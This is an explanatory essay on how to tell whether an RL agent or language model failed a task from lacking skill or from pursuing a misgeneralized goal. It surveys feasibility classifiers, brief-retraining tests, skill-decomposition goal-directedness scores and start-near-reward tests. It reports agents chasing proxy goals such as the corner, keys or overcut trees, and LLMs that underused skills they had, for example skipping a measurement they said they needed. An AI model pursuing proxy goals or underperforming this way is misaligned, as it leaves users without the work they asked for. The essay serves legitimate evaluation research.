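Suppose the mouse solved a level once but now always fails it. If s and r are equal and α is 0.5, the researchers' default, the output is 0.5. A classifier trained only on recent attempts would output 0. On an impossible level, s and p are 0, so the output is 0.

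The formula also gives zero for a solvable level that the mouse has never solved. Until the first success, the ideal classifier can't distinguish levels B and C from level A. A real neural network may do better by generalizing from similar levels that the mouse has solved. But generalizing can also make it classify an impossible level as feasible, an error the ideal classifier never makes.

FGE addresses this by deliberately training on some of the levels its classifier rejects. In one test, a hopping robot had to recover from starts near a gap between two platforms. By the middle of training, FGE devoted about a third of its samples to the gap, and the robot eventually learned to stay safe there. The classifier had initially labelled these starts infeasible only because the robot hadn't yet succeeded from them. FGE's policies covered over 50 per cent more of the challenging starting conditions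 than the best existing method did.

Even the evaluation had no definitive list of impossible conditions. The researchers counted a condition as feasible if any method they tried had solved it in any training run, so some of the conditions they excluded may have been solvable. An earlier method, FARR, trains a separate policy on each level to find the best possible result. This takes a lot of compute, and the policy can also fail on a hard level if it needs practice on easier ones first.

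FGE also assumes deterministic dynamics. If the mouse sometimes moved in the wrong direction at random, one success would show that it could reach the cheese, but not that any policy could do so reliably.

### Could this agent solve it?

Another kind of feasibility estimate depends on the agent's own policy. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that plan by proposing situations to reach, some of which are impossible. In their test game, the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster. It can't drop either, so once it has the sword, it can't return to a situation where it has no sword.

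Zhao and colleagues' evaluator predicts how many steps the agent would need to reach a proposed target. It learns by setting the estimate for the current situation to one more than the estimate for the next, so the estimate keeps growing for targets that the agent never reaches. Its training must include impossible targets, or it may wrongly rate them as reachable. Half of the training examples pair a situation with a target from the same episode. A quarter use targets from anywhere in the agent's experience of that task, and a quarter use the planner's proposals. In the sword-and-shield game, where the true distances could be calculated, the evaluator's estimates were closer to these than the original planner's were. With the evaluator, the agents chose impossible targets less often.

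A low estimate is more informative than a high one, which doesn't show whether the target is impossible or the agent is too weak to reach it. If a designer could tell a mouse to go to any square, they could choose the one with the cheese. A mouse that went there when told, but went to the corner when left alone, would clearly have the navigation skill. The mice in the cheese maze don't take instructions, so a designer would need less direct tests.

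### Brief further training

The most literal test of Shah and colleagues' condition is to do the tuning:

1. Copy the agent and train the copy on the failed level, or on several like it.
2. Train a fresh agent with the same network design on the same levels.
3. Compare how many steps each needs to reach, say, 80 per cent success on similar levels that neither has practised on.

The unpractised levels matter because an agent can master a single maze by memorizing the moves. If the copy needed 20,000 steps and the fresh agent needed 2 million, the copy evidently already had most of the necessary skill.

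The training may have taught the agent the skill instead of revealing it. Comparing it with a fresh agent only partly addresses this, because the fresh agent has to learn everything, including how to walk around walls. Suppose the cheese is behind a kind of door the mouse has never opened. The mouse might learn to open it in 100,000 steps, while the fresh agent needs 2 million for the whole task. The mouse learned 20 times faster even though it couldn't open the door beforehand. A better comparison would be with an agent that navigates equally well and has also never encountered that kind of door. If both take equally long, the training probably taught them the skill.

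The test can also underestimate the trained agent. If the copy always walks to the corner, it never finds the cheese and gets no reward to learn from. The fresh agent moves at random and may find the cheese within minutes. The trained agent would then look less capable than the fresh one. Showing both agents a few examples of the route to the cheese would reduce this problem, and Shah and colleagues' definition allows this because it doesn't restrict the method of tuning.

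In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It learned to chop as fast as it could, destroyed nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues count the overcutting as goal misgeneralization. The slow recovery seems to conflict with their requirement of quick tuning, although leaving a tree standing takes little skill. The agent may have recovered slowly because, with so few trees left, it had so little reward to learn from.

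### Testing one skill at a time

Another approach is to separately measure the skills a task requires, predict how well the agent should do if it used them fully, and compare the prediction with how well it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy.

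The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they added errors drawn from that record to the blocks' true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was the prediction for a model that used its measuring skill fully. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

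A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its skills.

Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 for goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. One measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Encouragement in the instructions improved the result, but it stayed well below the level expected from the models' separate skills. On another task, building two towers of similar height, no model performed perfectly, but two had very high goal-directedness scores because they made about as many mistakes as expected.

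Suppose separate tests show that a mouse can detect the cheese on 90 per cent of levels and navigate well enough to reach it on 80 per cent. If the two skills are independent, the mouse should succeed on 72 per cent of levels. If it succeeds on only 10 per cent, and a mouse acting at random succeeds on 2 per cent, the score is (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.72 − 0.02), or about 0.11. A lack of these two skills would then explain little of the failure.

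The method has three weaknesses. First, the agent may have every separate skill and still not know how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked for this by reading the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, though on some tasks only after a hint. A mouse leaves no such record. Second, the method works only if the agent makes a full effort on the separate tests. A mouse that only seeks the corner won't show that it can navigate to other squares, so the designer can test it only on routes to the corner. Third, a low score shows that the agent didn't use its skills for the stated goal, but doesn't show what it did instead. Everitt and colleagues didn't measure whether their models were pursuing other goals, such as finishing quickly.

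An agent that shows a skill on other levels may still be unable to use it on the level it failed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* raises this problem for its own test, since an unusual input can disrupt a system that normally performs well. Separate tests of the skill should therefore use levels as similar as possible to the failed one.

### Starting close to the reward

Moving the starting square is an easier way to vary how much skill a level demands. The designer can start the mouse one square from the cheese, then two, four, eight and so on. If the mouse starts one square away and walks away from the cheese, poor navigation can't be the reason, because reaching the cheese takes a single move of a kind the mouse has made thousands of times.

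The cheese shouldn't lie between the mouse and the corner. Repeating the test with the cheese hidden, like the invisible coin in CoinRun, would show how many successes were accidental.

If the mouse succeeds from nearby and fails from further away, it may be getting lost on longer routes, or it may pursue both cheese and corners and go for the cheese only when it is close. Recording where the failed attempts ended would help distinguish these explanations, because a lost mouse should seldom end up in the corner.

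No published experiment appears to have used this test to separate the two failures. The closest is Langosco and colleagues' simulated capability failure, in which a policy had memorized the route from one starting square and moved at random when they changed the start. Their example shows why a designer should also vary the start on ordinary levels, because a mouse that reaches the corner from only one square has not learned to navigate.

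### Levels A, B and C

The table gives the results one would expect from the mouse in the earlier examples. They are predictions, not measurements.

| Test | A: walls enclose the cheese | B: difficult maze, cheese in the corner | C: cheese in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path solver | No route | Route exists | Route exists |
| Ideal feasibility classifier, before any success | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
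| Brief training, with the route shown if one exists | No improvement | Slow improvement | Fast improvement |
| Navigation tested separately | Good on easy mazes | Poor on mazes this hard | Good on easy mazes |
| Start beside the cheese | Misleading | Succeeds | Walks away |

The last test is misleading on level A because every square beside the cheese may be inside the enclosure, so starting the mouse there makes an impossible level solvable. The designer should therefore run the solver on the original level first, and test the agent only if a route exists.

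Brief training separates B from C less clearly than the table suggests. The mouse can already handle easy mazes, so it should also learn level B faster than a fresh agent. Whether level B counts as a capability failure then depends on how fast "quickly" is. Starting the mouse near the cheese doesn't require such a threshold, and it gives opposite results on the two levels.

### Is recognizing the cheese a skill?

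If the mouse on level C walks away from cheese on the next square, its goal may not be the cheese, or it may never have learned to detect cheese. The two definitions of goal misgeneralization treat the second case differently.

Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with the example of an agent that might not recognize a coin in a new place and competently goes to the wrong position. In their view, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what brings reward, so knowing that the coin matters is part of the goal.

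In Shah and colleagues' flight example, by contrast, an assistant that lacks the relevant feature isn't capable of the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* is more explicit, calling a system misaligned only if it can also distinguish between situations in which the user wants different things. By that standard, a mouse that can't tell a square with cheese from an empty one lacks a capability.

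When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. This shows that the agent hardly used the coin to decide where to go, but not whether it failed to detect the coin or detected it and ignored it.

An agent can also recognize an object and still make a mistake about it. In Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, the screen showed the keys the agent had already collected. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened. It had learned the wrong goal of pursuing keys, but it also failed to tell a usable key from a picture of one, which looks like a missing skill.

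Distinguishing between detecting the cheese and treating it as valuable resolves part of the disagreement. A designer could freeze most of the mouse's network and retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into moves. This resembles changing the flight assistant's weights without giving it a new feature. If the mouse quickly learned to seek cheese wherever it was placed, the earlier layers must already have carried information about the cheese's location. If it didn't, that information may have been missing or in a form the last layer couldn't use.

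A teacher often doesn't need to know whether the mouse failed to notice the cheese or didn't value it, because practice with cheese in varied places could fix both problems.

### What the tests cost

Sampling For Learnability scores a level with 2,000 steps of play. Testing a mouse from five distances, with ten attempts of up to 128 steps each, would take at most 6,400 steps. Brief training takes far more. At 200,000 steps per level, testing 5,000 levels would take a billion steps, not counting those for the fresh agents. That is five times as many as Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to train an agent in the cheese maze.

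A teacher could instead use brief training only on a small sample of solvable levels where regret has stayed high. Twenty such levels would take 4 million steps, or 2 per cent of the same training run. The fresh agents' results don't depend on the current mouse, so the teacher could reuse them throughout training. The teacher would have to repeat the mouse's own tests from time to time, because the mouse's skills and goal can both change as it learns.
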